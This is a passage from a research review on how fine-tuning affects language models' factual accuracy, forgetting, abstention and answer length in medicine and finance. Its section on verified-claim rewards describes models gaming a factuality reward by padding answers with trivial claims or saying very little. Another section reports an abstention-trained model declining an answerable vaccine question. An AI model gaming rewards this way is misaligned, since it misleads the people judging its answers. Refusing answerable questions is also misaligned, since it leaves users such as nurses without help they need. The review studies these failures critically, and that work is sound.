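A follow-up study by Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, casts some doubt on the idea that models simply learn to guess. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. The model learned about 95% of the unknown facts, so fine-tuning can add knowledge. But its accuracy on other facts it had known beforehand fell by about 15 percentage points from a peak of 93%. There was no such fall when they left out the unknown facts.

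They then invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), while others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on a million facts about realistic names cut accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million facts about codes cut it by at most 4 points. Names that were part word and part code fell in between. This suggests that the model wasn't merely learning to guess, which should have reduced accuracy by similar amounts for both kinds of name.

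Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory. In rough terms, learning one new fact affects an old one as follows:

change in an answer's score = learning rate × answer term × overlap

The overlap is the similarity between the model's internal representations of the two names, and the answer term depends on the answers. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the model represents the two names similarly. If "Greece" overtakes "Italy", the model wrongly places Milan in Greece. Learning a fact about a random code does little harm to the answer for Milan, because the code has little overlap with Milan.

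However, the experiment doesn't rule out guessing, because it includes only questions the model could answer before training. A habit of guessing would show up mainly on questions it could never answer. The model may also have learned to treat codes as a separate kind of question.

None of these experiments used medical or financial facts. Medicine could be especially vulnerable to this kind of interference because drugs of the same class often have similar names, such as atorvastatin and rosuvastatin.

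The damage is also partly avoidable. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, the model learned the question format and almost none of the new facts, and it kept its old ones. For developers who do want to add facts, they tested self-distillation, which penalises the model for drifting away from an earlier copy of itself:

total loss = task loss + λ × difference from the earlier copy's output probabilities

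The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. With this method the model learned nearly as many new facts, and the loss of old ones shrank from 15 points to about 2.

Ordinary instruction data did much less damage. Standard fine-tuning on 15,000 general instructions left accuracy on known facts only 2.6 points below the base model's, though 7.4 points below the best level reached in any run.

### Which new facts do the most damage

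The overall share of new facts may matter less than how they are grouped. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on facts about 2,000 of them. Then they fine-tuned it on questions in which all the facts of one type were new and those of the other three types came from the earlier training, and tested it on people included in that earlier training.

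| Type of fact that was new | Accuracy on that type, all training facts familiar | Accuracy on that type, all its training facts new |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% |
| Major | 51.9% | 24.4% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% |

Accuracy on the affected type fell by at least half each time, while accuracy on the other types fell by about 3 points at most. Keeping some familiar facts of the same type in the training set prevented much of the loss. Without them, even a small number of new facts greatly reduced accuracy. If this carries over to medicine, a hospital that fine-tunes a model on unfamiliar dosing rules should include some doses the model already knows.

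The errors spread more to tasks with similar wording than to tasks with similar meaning. After training on new facts, accuracy fell by 25.6% on the task itself. It fell by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, such as asking whether a birth year is even instead of odd, and by 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning in different words.

Dang and colleagues found that the model attended less to the person's name in the question. Adding familiar facts at the end of training largely reversed the damage, and it helped even with types of fact that the added examples didn't cover. This suggests that the model still held many of the facts it seemed to have lost but had become worse at retrieving them.

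Their explanation is hard to reconcile with that of Zucchet and colleagues, who found that attention stayed stable. The two groups studied models that differed greatly in size and training, so each explanation could be right for the models that group studied.

### A model fine-tuned on software documentation

A model that can answer its training questions may still be unable to use the facts in them. Porwal and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, using Llama-2-7B-chat, an old general-purpose model. They trained it with QLoRA for four passes on 1,260 questions and answers about Lamini, a software library. This subject was useful because it was largely new to the model, though it is outside medicine and finance.

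The model answered 44% of test questions correctly, answered another 38% correctly but added unrequested detail, and answered 18% wrongly. The exact percentages correspond to 43, 37 and 18 answers out of 98, although the paper describes a test set of 140. Most test questions closely resembled a training question, which makes the success rate of about 80% less impressive. Porwal and colleagues also compared each answer with the answer to the most similar training question.

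To find out whether the model had learned anything it could use, the researchers picked 39 names of functions and settings from the documentation. The purpose was clear from 23 of the names, such as "cancel_job", while the other 16, such as "improve", were less helpful. Each name had to pass one test before going on to the next.

| Test | Self-explanatory names passed | Other names passed |
|---|---|---|
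| Describe what it does | 20 of 23 | 3 of 16 |
| Name it when given a task | 9 of 20 | 0 of 3 |
| Pick it from similar names | 1 of 9 | none left |
| Compare it with a similar tool | 0 of 1 | none left |

The paper reports 0% retrieval for uncommon names and 0% on advanced reasoning, but the first figure is based on three names and the second on one. The first row is better evidence. The model could describe most functions whose names indicated what they did but few of the others, so it was probably inferring the answers from the names. In the one reasoning test, it correctly described a Lamini function and a function from another product as both filtering data, but then answered that they had no similarity.

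Porwal and colleagues didn't give the same questions to the base model, Llama-2-7B-chat, so the extra detail in 38% of the fine-tuned model's answers may not be a result of fine-tuning. They also acknowledge that their dataset may have been too small for the model to learn much from.

### Medical jargon in Llama 3.1

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) tested whether medical training improves a model's grasp of medical terms. It compared the general Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a same-sized medical version of Llama 3.1. In one task, the models had to choose the right definition of a term in a clinical note from five options. In the other, they had to decide whether a word in a note was jargon that a layperson was unlikely to understand.

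| Task | General model | Medical model | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the definition | 76.1% | 74.1% | 1,495 |
| Identify jargon | 58.8% | 53.1% | 2,990 |

The 2-point gap on definitions is small enough to be due to chance, but the gap on identifying jargon is too large for that. The medical model did little better than a coin toss on that task. It was also overconfident on both tasks. When it was most confident, it was right less often than its stated probabilities implied.

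The medical model's problem with jargon was mostly that it applied the label too readily. The two models disagreed on 565 items, and in all but two the medical model called the word jargon and the general model didn't. The medical model was wrong in 367 of those 563 cases, on words such as "tablet" and "addiction", and right in 196. This is a fault, but it isn't the same as getting medical facts wrong. The models did about equally well on the definitions task, which is closer to a test of factual knowledge.

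Keng and Sun then looked inside both models. The score a model gives to each answer is a sum of contributions from its components, which are its attention heads and feed-forward blocks:

score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Each c is one component's direct contribution, and each w is a weight that normally equals 1. The researchers measured how accurate each component would be if it alone chose the answer. On the definitions task, the same four components were the most accurate in both models, and the overall rankings were similar. Medical training seems to have made some existing components more influential without moving the knowledge elsewhere. One attention head that was good at choosing definitions also pushed the medical model towards calling ordinary words jargon.

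When Keng and Sun adjusted the weights, reducing that head's to about zero, the medical model's accuracy at identifying jargon rose to 56.1%. This recovers only about half of the 5.7-point gap, although they describe it as closing the gap. The adjustment made almost no difference on definitions.

The analysis leaves out components' indirect effects on one another, so it could have missed some reorganisation. It also covers only one pair of models, and Keng and Sun say they can't separate the effect of medical training from other differences in how UltraMedical was made. The results still fit the view that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses its existing knowledge, though in this case the change didn't help.

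### Training for factuality itself

If fine-tuning mainly changes how a model answers, developers should be able to use it to make answers more accurate. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, did this with a method called FactTune. For medicine, they started with 900 questions about 150 common conditions and proceeded as follows:

1. They sampled six answers to each question from a model.
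2. They gave each answer its FActScore, with Wikipedia as the source.
3. They compared every pair of answers to the same question, 15 pairs in all, and marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred.
4. They trained the model on these preferences.

Another version of the method needs no reference text. It turns each claim into a question, asks a model the question 20 times, and scores the claim by the share of responses that give the most common answer. If the model answers "Paris" 18 times out of 20, the claim scores 0.9.

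The training step uses direct preference optimisation, which minimises this loss for a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(A)/p₀(A)) − log(p(B)/p₀(B))])

Here p is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, p₀ is the probability it assigned before this training, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the probability of A increases relative to that of B. The number β controls how far the model can move from its starting point.

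Tian and colleagues tested Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on 50 other conditions:

| Training | Correct claims per answer | Incorrect claims per answer | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 11.75 | 6.75 | 63.5% |
| FactTune, Wikipedia scores | 12.53 | 3.47 | 78.3% |
| FactTune, confidence scores | 11.41 | 4.80 | 70.4% |

The version of FactTune that scored answers against Wikipedia nearly halved the errors without removing correct information. The medical conditions in the test did not appear in the training questions, so newly learned facts are unlikely to explain much of the gain. The version that scored answers by the model's own confidence used no outside facts.

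The same kind of automatic score guided the training and measured the result, which could have inflated the measured improvement. But human checkers also found that the share of medical facts Llama 1 got right rose from 66% to 84%. The method did much less for Llama-2-7B-chat, which had already been trained on human preferences. Its errors fell from 5.50 to 5.25 per answer.

### Rewarding verified claims

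Newer projects check claims during reinforcement learning, but a model can raise its reward without giving better answers. Suppose the reward falls as the share of false claims rises. An answer with 2 false claims out of 10 has an error rate of 20%, and adding 10 true but trivial claims cuts it to 10%. The model can also avoid errors by saying very little. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that even a reward for both accuracy and detail can produce irrelevant answers.

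*Baichuan-M3* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese medical model with 235 billion parameters, describes a reward designed to avoid this. It groups claims that say the same thing, gives more weight to those central to the answer, and penalises those that a search refutes or can't settle. The total is:

reward = task reward + λ × factuality penalty

The penalty is negative. The factor λ is close to 0 when the task reward is below 0.75 and close to 1 when it is above 0.95, so the model learns to give good medical answers before false claims lower its reward by much.

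| | Without factuality reward | With factuality reward |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted claims | 4.68% | 2.45% |
| Uncertain claims | 3.64% | 2.07% |
| HealthBench score | 66.2 | 65.1 |

With the reward, refuted claims fell by almost half, and the HealthBench score dropped by about one point. Because the comparison used the same model with and without the reward, it is good evidence that the reward made the difference. But the developers were testing their own product, using a stricter version of the checker that had guided its training. The general model GPT-5.2 had a slightly lower rate of refuted claims than the model trained with the reward, at 2.37%.

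*Baichuan-M3* attributes the gain to keeping the model's claims within its existing knowledge, not to adding knowledge. Its developers compared the model's false claims with its apparent beliefs, which they probed separately. The two matched for 44.9% of refuted claims, a higher share than before the factuality training. The report calls the remaining errors "predominantly" honest ones, which overstates a figure below half.

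Other projects have adapted the idea to narrower tasks. *G-CARL* (2026) trains a model to explain medical reports to patients and checks its claims against drug labels, textbooks and clinical guidelines. In finance, *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification* also rewards the model for including at least as many pieces of information as its base model, so that it can't raise its score by leaving things out. That project concerns faithfulness to supplied documents, and evidence on closed-book financial answers is still lacking.

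### Rewarding "I don't know"

Developers can also train a model to abstain. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, whereas the ordinary version answered everything and got 43.0% right. Out of 100 questions, that means about 36 right and 22 wrong answers instead of 43 right and 57 wrong, which would be a good trade in most medical settings. Longer training reduced the ordinary version's accuracy, but it didn't reduce the abstaining model's accuracy on the questions it answered.

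*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses a reward to encourage models to say "I don't know" when they are unsure of the answer to a medical exam question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points. If a model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, so the model should answer only when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is 50% when λ is 1 and 83% when λ is 5.

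Before the penalty training, telling the model about the penalty did not make it abstain more. When the stated penalty rose from 1 to 5, its abstention rate fell slightly, from 6.6% to 5.9%. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Knowing When to Abstain* that even very accurate models often fail to abstain on medical questions when they are uncertain. Offering an explicit option to abstain helped far more than using a larger model or a more advanced prompt.

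Abstention training can also make a model decline questions it should answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) presents a medical exam question about what a vaccine vial monitor indicates. The trained model chose "I Don't Know", although the question has a correct answer and a nurse who needed it would have got no help. The paper counts this response as a success on the grounds that the question lacks context.

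### Facts, training signal and amount of training

Longer training does little harm by itself, but it makes the damage from new facts much worse. When Gekhman and colleagues trained only on facts the model already knew, 50 passes gave almost the same accuracy as stopping early. Dang and colleagues tested new facts using continued pretraining on question-and-answer text. Under their original settings, making all the birth years in the training data new cut accuracy on familiar birth years from 65.5% to 56.0%. When they updated the weights after every example instead of every 16, the same change cut accuracy from 41.9% to 1.9%. This is worrying for developers who train on billions of tokens of journal articles or company filings, though real collections also repeat many facts the model already knows.

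A model can learn to fabricate without being taught new facts or trained for long. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a medical model that looks up evidence before it answers. When it was rewarded only for its final answer, it learned to answer correctly but stopped relying on the evidence. With an added reward for faithfulness, its fabrication rate was 4.7%, the lowest of any model tested. Li and Liu's template injection also looks more like a learned habit than the result of memorising new facts, since their prose model saw each example only once.

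The training signal therefore seems to matter most for whether a model fabricates, since changing the reward can make the same model fabricate more or less. New facts in the data matter more for whether it keeps what it already knew, and the amount of training affects how much it loses. This ranking combines results from separate experiments. A proper test would vary all three factors in one medical or financial model, which none of these studies did.

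## Whether gains carry over to other tasks and domains

Medical fine-tuning can fail to help a model with new medical tasks, and it can also damage abilities unrelated to medicine. Users soon ask a model to do tasks it wasn't trained on. A hospital might fine-tune a model on exam questions and then have it read clinical notes, a task on which the medical models in Jeong and colleagues' study did worse than their base models more often than they did better. Staff may also ask the same model to draft a rota or check a budget.

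### New tasks in finance

*FinNLI* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can tell if one financial statement follows from another, which takes much the same skill as checking a summary against its source. Suppose the first statement is that a company has stable cash flow, but it has lost market share and its costs have risen for two years. The second is that the company is probably under growing financial pressure. The model has to decide whether the second statement follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

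The first statement in each pair came from an annual report, SEC filing or earnings call, and a language model wrote the second. Three finance professionals labelled each of the 3,304 pairs in the test set. The score is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels.

| Model | Type | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FinMA-7B | finance | 23.2 |
| FinMA-30B | finance | 29.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | general | 34.9 |
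| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | general | 71.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | general | 78.6 |

Random guessing would score about 33 on this test, and always giving the most common label would score about 19. The two FinMA models did worse than random guessing, probably because they favoured one label or gave no usable label. Neither model gave a meaningful explanation when Magomere and colleagues asked for its reasoning. But Llama-2-7B-chat barely beat random guessing, so it had little skill at this task to lose through financial training.

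The comparison model is also probably the wrong one. Magomere and colleagues call it FinMA-7B's base model, but Kang and Liu (*Deficiency of Large Language Models in Finance*, 2023) identify the base as the original Llama 7B. If Kang and Liu are right, the 12-point gap also reflects Meta's chat training and the improvements in Llama 2.

A fairer comparison in the same study is between two much smaller models, the general model RoBERTa-base and FiLM, a version of it with continued pretraining on financial documents. After Magomere and colleagues trained both on FinNLI's own examples, FiLM scored 70.1 and RoBERTa-base 69.8. That gap is no larger than the variation between training runs, so the financial pretraining made no clear difference.

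Training on the task mattered far more than training on financial text. BART-Large-MNLI, a general model with only 406 million parameters, had been trained on the same task but not on financial text. It scored 72.1 on FinNLI, far better than FinMA, although its accuracy fell from about 90% on general text to 71% on financial text.

### FinMA's closed-book answers

Kang and Liu tested FinMA-7B against the original Llama 7B on financial facts. The models had to expand 192 acronyms, name companies from their stock symbols, and explain 160 terms chosen because few people look them up on Wikipedia. Kang and Liu scored the explanations with FActScore, using Wikipedia as the source.

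| Test | Llama 7B | FinMA-7B | Llama 7B, with examples | FinMA-7B, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acronyms | 40.5% | 30.4% | 54.3% | 36.5% |
| Stock symbols | 14.3% | 7.4% | 22.7% | 9.8% |
| Obscure terms | 46.3% | 25.6% | 49.3% | 27.6% |

FinMA did worse on every test, and Wikipedia supported only about a quarter of the claims in its explanations, so it became less factual within its own field. Kang and Liu attribute this to weaker instruction following, since FinMA's developers had trained it on just five kinds of financial task. But the gap grew on all three tests when the prompt included worked examples, which should have narrowed it if FinMA had only forgotten how to lay out an answer. A model that is bad at following instructions may also be bad at learning from examples, so the results don't settle whether FinMA lost facts or lost the ability to give them when asked.

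Dragon LLM's five finance models, trained on a broader mixture of data, all improved on a very similar acronym test. FinMA is also an early model, so its results are better evidence against training on a few narrow tasks than against financial training in general.

### Other medical exams and longer documents

In medicine, gains on one exam carry over to some others. *CPR for LLMs* (Ki, Nam and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two general models on 8,000 examples from PubMedQA, which asks questions about research abstracts. It then tested both models on PubMedQA and on two medical exams left out of the training.

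| Test | Gemma 3 4B, before → after | Llama 3.1 8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 54.3% → 75.7% | 68.0% → 75.2% |
| MedQA | 28.0% → 41.1% | 44.0% → 52.0% |
| CareQA | 38.1% → 39.3% | 50.8% → 50.4% |

Both models improved on MedQA but changed little on CareQA. Gemma's MedQA score started close to the 25% expected from guessing, so it may mainly have learned how to work through a multiple-choice question. Ki and colleagues wrote the training examples in a layout suited to such exams. But CareQA is multiple choice too, so the layout can't be the whole explanation.

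Medical models may also do worse than general ones when they have to read more text. *Fine-tuning medical language models for enhanced long-contextual understanding and domain expertise* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on Chinese medical exam questions, providing the textbook material needed to answer them. The five general models scored between 37.5% and 75.8%, and the six medical models between 4.7% and 34.7%.

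These scores are weak evidence about long documents. The sample passage that Yang and colleagues print is only a paragraph long. They also didn't compare the medical models with their own base models, and the general models included GPT-4 and Qwen-max, which are much larger than the medical ones.

The evaluation also required option letters alone and counted any answer with an explanation as wrong. In the sample question, about the signs of an eye disease, all five options were correct. HuatuoGPT-II, the model with the lowest score, correctly identified all five signs from the passage, but its answer counts as wrong because it wrote them in a short paragraph instead of giving only the letters.

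In a more controlled part of the study, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the general model Qwen1.5 in four sizes. Raising the medical share of the fine-tuning data from 10% to 90% lowered scores on the same exams at every size, by 3.0 to 5.3 points. So general examples prepared the models better for an open-book medical exam than medical examples did. The MEDSYN results, in which two medical models did better without the written history, are consistent with this. Without scores for Qwen1.5 before fine-tuning, it's unclear whether the mostly medical mixture made it worse or just helped it less.

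### What a model loses outside its field

Fine-tuning changes weights that a model also uses for unrelated tasks, so learning new facts can make it lose old ones. Researchers measure this loss, called catastrophic forgetting, by giving the model the same general tests before and after training. The usual test of general knowledge is MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. These include anatomy and clinical knowledge, so a medical model could maintain its overall score while getting worse at law or physics. IFEval tests instruction following with requests that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a required format.

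*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on both tests for a small Qwen model before and after medical training. The table shows them alongside the results of Ki and colleagues, who didn't use IFEval. The medical scores are averages over three exams, and the financial score is for FinQA alone.

| Model | Training | Score in the field | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
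| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | medical | 72.6 → 73.6 | 79.3 → 78.3 | 85.0 → 75.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | medical | 40.1 → 52.0 | 54.2 → 51.9 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | medical | 54.3 → 59.2 | 57.2 → 53.3 | not tested |
| Gemma 3 4B | financial | 23.8 → 55.8 | 54.2 → 25.3 | not tested |

Qwen gained one point in medicine but lost almost ten in instruction following. Its MMLU score fell by only one point, so a developer who relied on MMLU would have missed most of the decline.

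The financial result is much worse. Gemma's FinQA score more than doubled, but its MMLU score fell to the level of random guessing. Ki and colleagues supplied the relevant passages with each question, so the gain was in calculation rather than in knowledge of financial facts. They report only the MMLU score, not the answers, so Gemma may have lost the knowledge or stopped reasoning its way to an answer letter.

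This doesn't show that financial training does more damage than medical training, because Ki and colleagues included worked examples from MMLU in their medical training prompts. Those examples could have helped the medical models keep their MMLU scores.

Some forgetting seems to come from fine-tuning on any small set of examples, whatever their subject, so the domain may not be the main cause. When Ki and colleagues trained Gemma on 8,000 general instructions, its MMLU score fell from 54.2 to 47.7, a bigger loss than after medical training.

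### Medical models on arithmetic and everyday questions

Exam scores don't measure whether a model's written reasoning is related to its answer. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested this by editing medical questions and observing what changed. When they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and chose the same drug.

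For 72.9% of such edits across 11 open models, the reasoning didn't mention the change and the answer stayed the same. Keeping the answer was usually reasonable, since two clinicians found the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of the edited questions they reviewed. But reasoning based on the question should at least have mentioned the new detail. The rate was between 72% and 94% for the general models and 68% for Med42-8B, the most accurate of the medical models, so medical training made little difference to it.

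Xu and colleagues then gave four medical models arithmetic problems and common-sense questions. This time they edited the models' own reasoning, for example by deleting a step or changing a number, and let the models continue from there. They scored the results as follows:

score = 0.5 × share of answers that changed after a meaningful edit + 0.5 × share that stayed the same after a harmless edit

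A model that ignored every edit would score 0.5, and so would one that changed its answers at random.

Med42-8B's faithfulness score was 0.005 higher on arithmetic than in medicine and 0.001 lower on common sense. Xu and colleagues describe this as retaining its score, but that score was only 0.53 in medicine. Meditron-7B scored 0.50 in medicine, 0.037 higher on arithmetic, and 0.060 lower on common sense.

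Xu and colleagues dismiss BioMistral-7B's high arithmetic score of 0.84 as an artefact, because the model wrote hardly any reasoning for them to edit. OpenBioLLM-8B had the same problem. Both models also wrote little on medical questions, averaging about 21 words of reasoning compared with about 160 for the whole group, so the switch to non-medical questions didn't cause the lack of reasoning. Medical training might have, but the results can't confirm it because Xu and colleagues didn't run the base models on the arithmetic and common-sense questions.

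### Factuality and safety

None of these results shows a gain in factuality carrying over from one field to another. Ki and colleagues and Diao and colleagues measured exam answers and instruction following, while Xu and colleagues measured how edits changed answers, and none of them counted false claims in free text.

There is some evidence that factuality gains carry over on a smaller scale than from one domain to another. Dang and colleagues' remedy for forgotten facts also helped with types of fact it didn't cover. Training a model to make fewer false claims about drug doses could plausibly also reduce its false claims about company revenues. To test this, researchers would need to count the false claims in a model's financial answers before and after medical training.

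The same studies also don't test refusals, such as whether a medical model still declines to help with a poisoning. Xu and colleagues calculated a hazard score, which gives the most weight to answers that switch from a serious diagnosis to a harmless one after an edit. Medical models averaged 0.11 and general models 0.09, where lower is safer. That gap means very little because the score depends on a list of keywords such as "sepsis" and "stroke". When two clinicians reviewed 75 changed answers, they agreed that 10 were harmful, while the keyword method flagged only two of the 75.

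Experiments that train a model on deliberately bad medical or financial advice can't fill this gap, because a hospital or bank will normally train on answers it believes to be correct.

Qwen's loss of almost ten points on IFEval is a more practical worry. Hospitals often put safety rules in the prompt, such as never recommending a dose without a source. IFEval doesn't test rules like that, but a model that has become worse at keeping to a word limit may well have become worse at following safety rules too.

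### Mixing in general data

The simplest remedy for forgetting is to include general examples in the training data. In *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ding and Wang (2025) trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on 17% medical questions and 83% general examples, trying eight public collections of general examples. The model's average score on four general tests was 39.0 before training and between 35.9 and 38.8 afterwards, depending on the collection. Its IFEval score rose with seven of the eight collections, but its score on hard mathematics fell with all of them, from 23.3 to as low as 15.4.

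Ding and Wang suspected that the public collections were too different from Meta's original training data, which Meta hasn't released, so they had Llama generate a substitute. They gave the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and it wrote a plausible user request. They repeated this 100,000 times. Llama, GPT-4 and a larger Qwen model each wrote three answers to every request, and all three models scored all nine answers. Training on the best answers together with the medical data gave an average of 39.2, so the model lost nothing overall.

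Ding and Wang's method requires 900,000 answers and 2.7 million scores before fine-tuning starts, and its training set is about six times as large as the medical data alone. Whether the method reduces medical accuracy is unknown, because Ding and Wang say it improves performance on the specialised task but report only general scores. They also don't report a model trained on medical data alone, so the general data may not fully explain their results. Their training was very gentle, with one pass over the data at one twentieth of the learning rate that Ki and colleagues used for six passes.

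Yang and colleagues fine-tuned their six medical models again on general examples. Four improved on the open-book exams, by 5 to 13.5 points. DISC-MedLLM's score fell by 4.8 points, and PULSE's barely changed. HuatuoGPT-II gained the most but scored only 18.2%, and some of its gain probably came from learning to give its answer as a letter.

### Gentler training

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step, so lowering it should reduce forgetting, at the risk of learning less. A method called TALR scales the rate for each token according to the model's confidence in it. Diao and colleagues tested TALR only on mathematics. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, TALR caused slightly less forgetting in one of three models and more in the other two, where it also improved mathematics scores by 5 to 7 points less. However, they were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned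 TALR as carefully as their own.

Their method, EAFT, reduces the effect of training examples that contradict something the model is sure of. They blame forgetting mainly on these conflicts, because a confident model needs a large change in its weights before it will produce a different token. EAFT multiplies the usual loss for each token by a measure of the model's uncertainty:

loss = (H / ln 20) × −log p

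p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token, and H is the entropy over its 20 most likely tokens. H is close to 0 when one token has nearly all the probability and reaches ln 20, or about 3.0, when all 20 are equally likely.

Suppose the model assigns 97% probability to one token and 1% to each of three others, and the training text contains one of those three. The ordinary loss is 4.6. The entropy is low, at 0.17, so EAFT reduces the loss to about 0.26. If the model assigns 10% to each of ten tokens, the ordinary loss is 2.3 and EAFT reduces it only to about 1.8. Training therefore changes the model mostly where its predictions were uncertain.

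On the medical data, EAFT matched ordinary fine-tuning in medicine (73.7 against 73.6) and kept Qwen's IFEval score at 81.7 instead of 75.3. But Diao and colleagues acknowledge that it also preserves a model's confident mistakes and is unsuitable for correcting outdated facts. That is a serious drawback in medicine, where a model may assign high probability to a recommendation that doctors have since abandoned.

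The benefit isn't reliable either. Ki and colleagues reran EAFT in their own medical tests, along with LfU, a method that trains a model to keep its internal representations stable under a simulated harmful update. The general score below averages MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests.

| Method | Gemma, medical | Gemma, general | Llama, medical | Llama, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 40.1 | 59.2 | 54.3 | 63.4 |
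| Ordinary fine-tuning | 52.0 | 55.8 | 59.2 | 56.9 |
| EAFT | 48.6 | 52.4 | 59.7 | 61.3 |
| LfU | 46.5 | 56.6 | 60.4 | 64.9 |
| CPR (routing) | 53.4 | 61.9 | 61.7 | 64.4 |

EAFT worked well for Llama but made Gemma worse on both measures. In finance it hardly helped, leaving Gemma's MMLU score at 27.0.

Ki and colleagues argue that any method that keeps everything in one set of weights must lose general ability to gain specialised ability. But in their results, LfU raised both of Llama's scores above their starting points, which contradicts this claim. LfU also used low-rank adapters, while ordinary fine-tuning changed all the weights, so the adapters may account for some of LfU's success.

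### Keeping both models

CPR, the method Ki and colleagues propose, keeps both the base model and the fine-tuned model and uses a small network called a router to choose between them for each token. Ki and colleagues trained the router to recognise tokens that the base model predicted wrongly and the fine-tuned model predicted correctly.

For each token the router estimates the probability p that the fine-tuned model is needed, then averages p with its previous running value m:

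new m = 0.5 × old m + 0.5 × p

The base model generates the token if m is below 0.35, and the fine-tuned model does if m is above 0.65. In between, CPR blends their predictions. Because m is a running average, CPR doesn't constantly switch between the models. For example, if m starts at 0 and p is 0.9 for two tokens in a row, m rises to 0.45 at the first token, where CPR blends the models, and to 0.675 at the second, where the fine-tuned model takes over.

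CPR scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning on both the medical and general averages, but it improved less on the task it was trained for. Gemma scored 66.8% on PubMedQA with CPR, compared with 75.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. In finance, CPR recovered much of the general knowledge lost in fine-tuning, with an MMLU score of 46.9, but it scored 45.9 on FinQA, compared with 55.8 for ordinary fine-tuning.

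Running two models takes more time and memory. On arithmetic problems, CPR took 1.40 times as long as the fine-tuned Gemma alone and used 16.6 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 8.1. A version that stores the fine-tuning as a low-rank adapter needed 8.8 gigabytes, but it took 1.49 times as long and was slightly less accurate.

Many organisations could do without the router. A bank that knows which jobs involve calculations from filings can send those to the fine-tuned model and everything else to the base model. With Gemma, that would give the fine-tuned model's 55.8 on FinQA and the base model's 54.2 on MMLU, both well above CPR's scores. With an adapter, the bank would need only one copy of the main weights and could switch the adapter on or off for each job.

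## Answer length and conciseness

Fine-tuning can also change how much a model writes. A longer answer gives a doctor or an analyst more information, but it takes longer to read and contains more statements that could be false.

In the CLEVER study, doctors rated the small medical model as more concise than GPT-4o. Few studies compare the length of a specialised model's answers with that of its base model's, and their results conflict.

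KMed-31B became wordier with medical training. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report*, its answers averaged about 4,100 characters on HealthBench Hard and 4,400 on HealthBench Professional, a set of conversations that doctors wrote while testing a chat assistant. The report's length-adjusted scores imply averages of about 2,600 and 3,300 for the base model, Gemma 4. *MedPsy* (2026) describes two small medical models whose answers mostly became shorter with medical training. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) found that general models wrote longer output after fine-tuning on clinicians' summaries of hospital stays.

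| Specialised model | Task | Base model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | HealthBench Hard | 2,600 characters | 4,100 characters |
| KMed-31B | HealthBench Professional | 3,300 characters | 4,400 characters |
| MedPsy-4B | Average of eight medical tests | 2,953 tokens | 909 tokens |
| MedPsy-1.7B | Average of eight medical tests | 1,901 tokens | 1,110 tokens |
| MedPsy-1.7B | HealthBench only | 1,327 tokens | 1,534 tokens |
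| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned | Hospital summaries | 193 words | 329 words |

The base models for MedPsy write out their reasoning before they answer, and the token counts probably include that reasoning. Much of the reduction may therefore be in text that a user wouldn't normally read.

The average for the hospital summaries is also a little misleading because a few very long ones, the longest at 3,751 words, pulled it up. The median rose only from 182 to 234 words, and the shortest quarter of the summaries got shorter. Fine-tuning made the summaries longer overall and their length much less predictable.

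The science models that Abu Ahmad and colleagues tested were no more consistent. When asked for 200 words, four of the seven wrote more than their base models and three wrote less. There is even less evidence for finance. Dragon LLM deliberately trained its models to answer succinctly, which may not be typical of financial models.

### Why length follows the training examples

A model ends its answer by outputting a special token. In supervised fine-tuning, this token follows every example answer, so the model learns the usual length of answers as well as their usual content.

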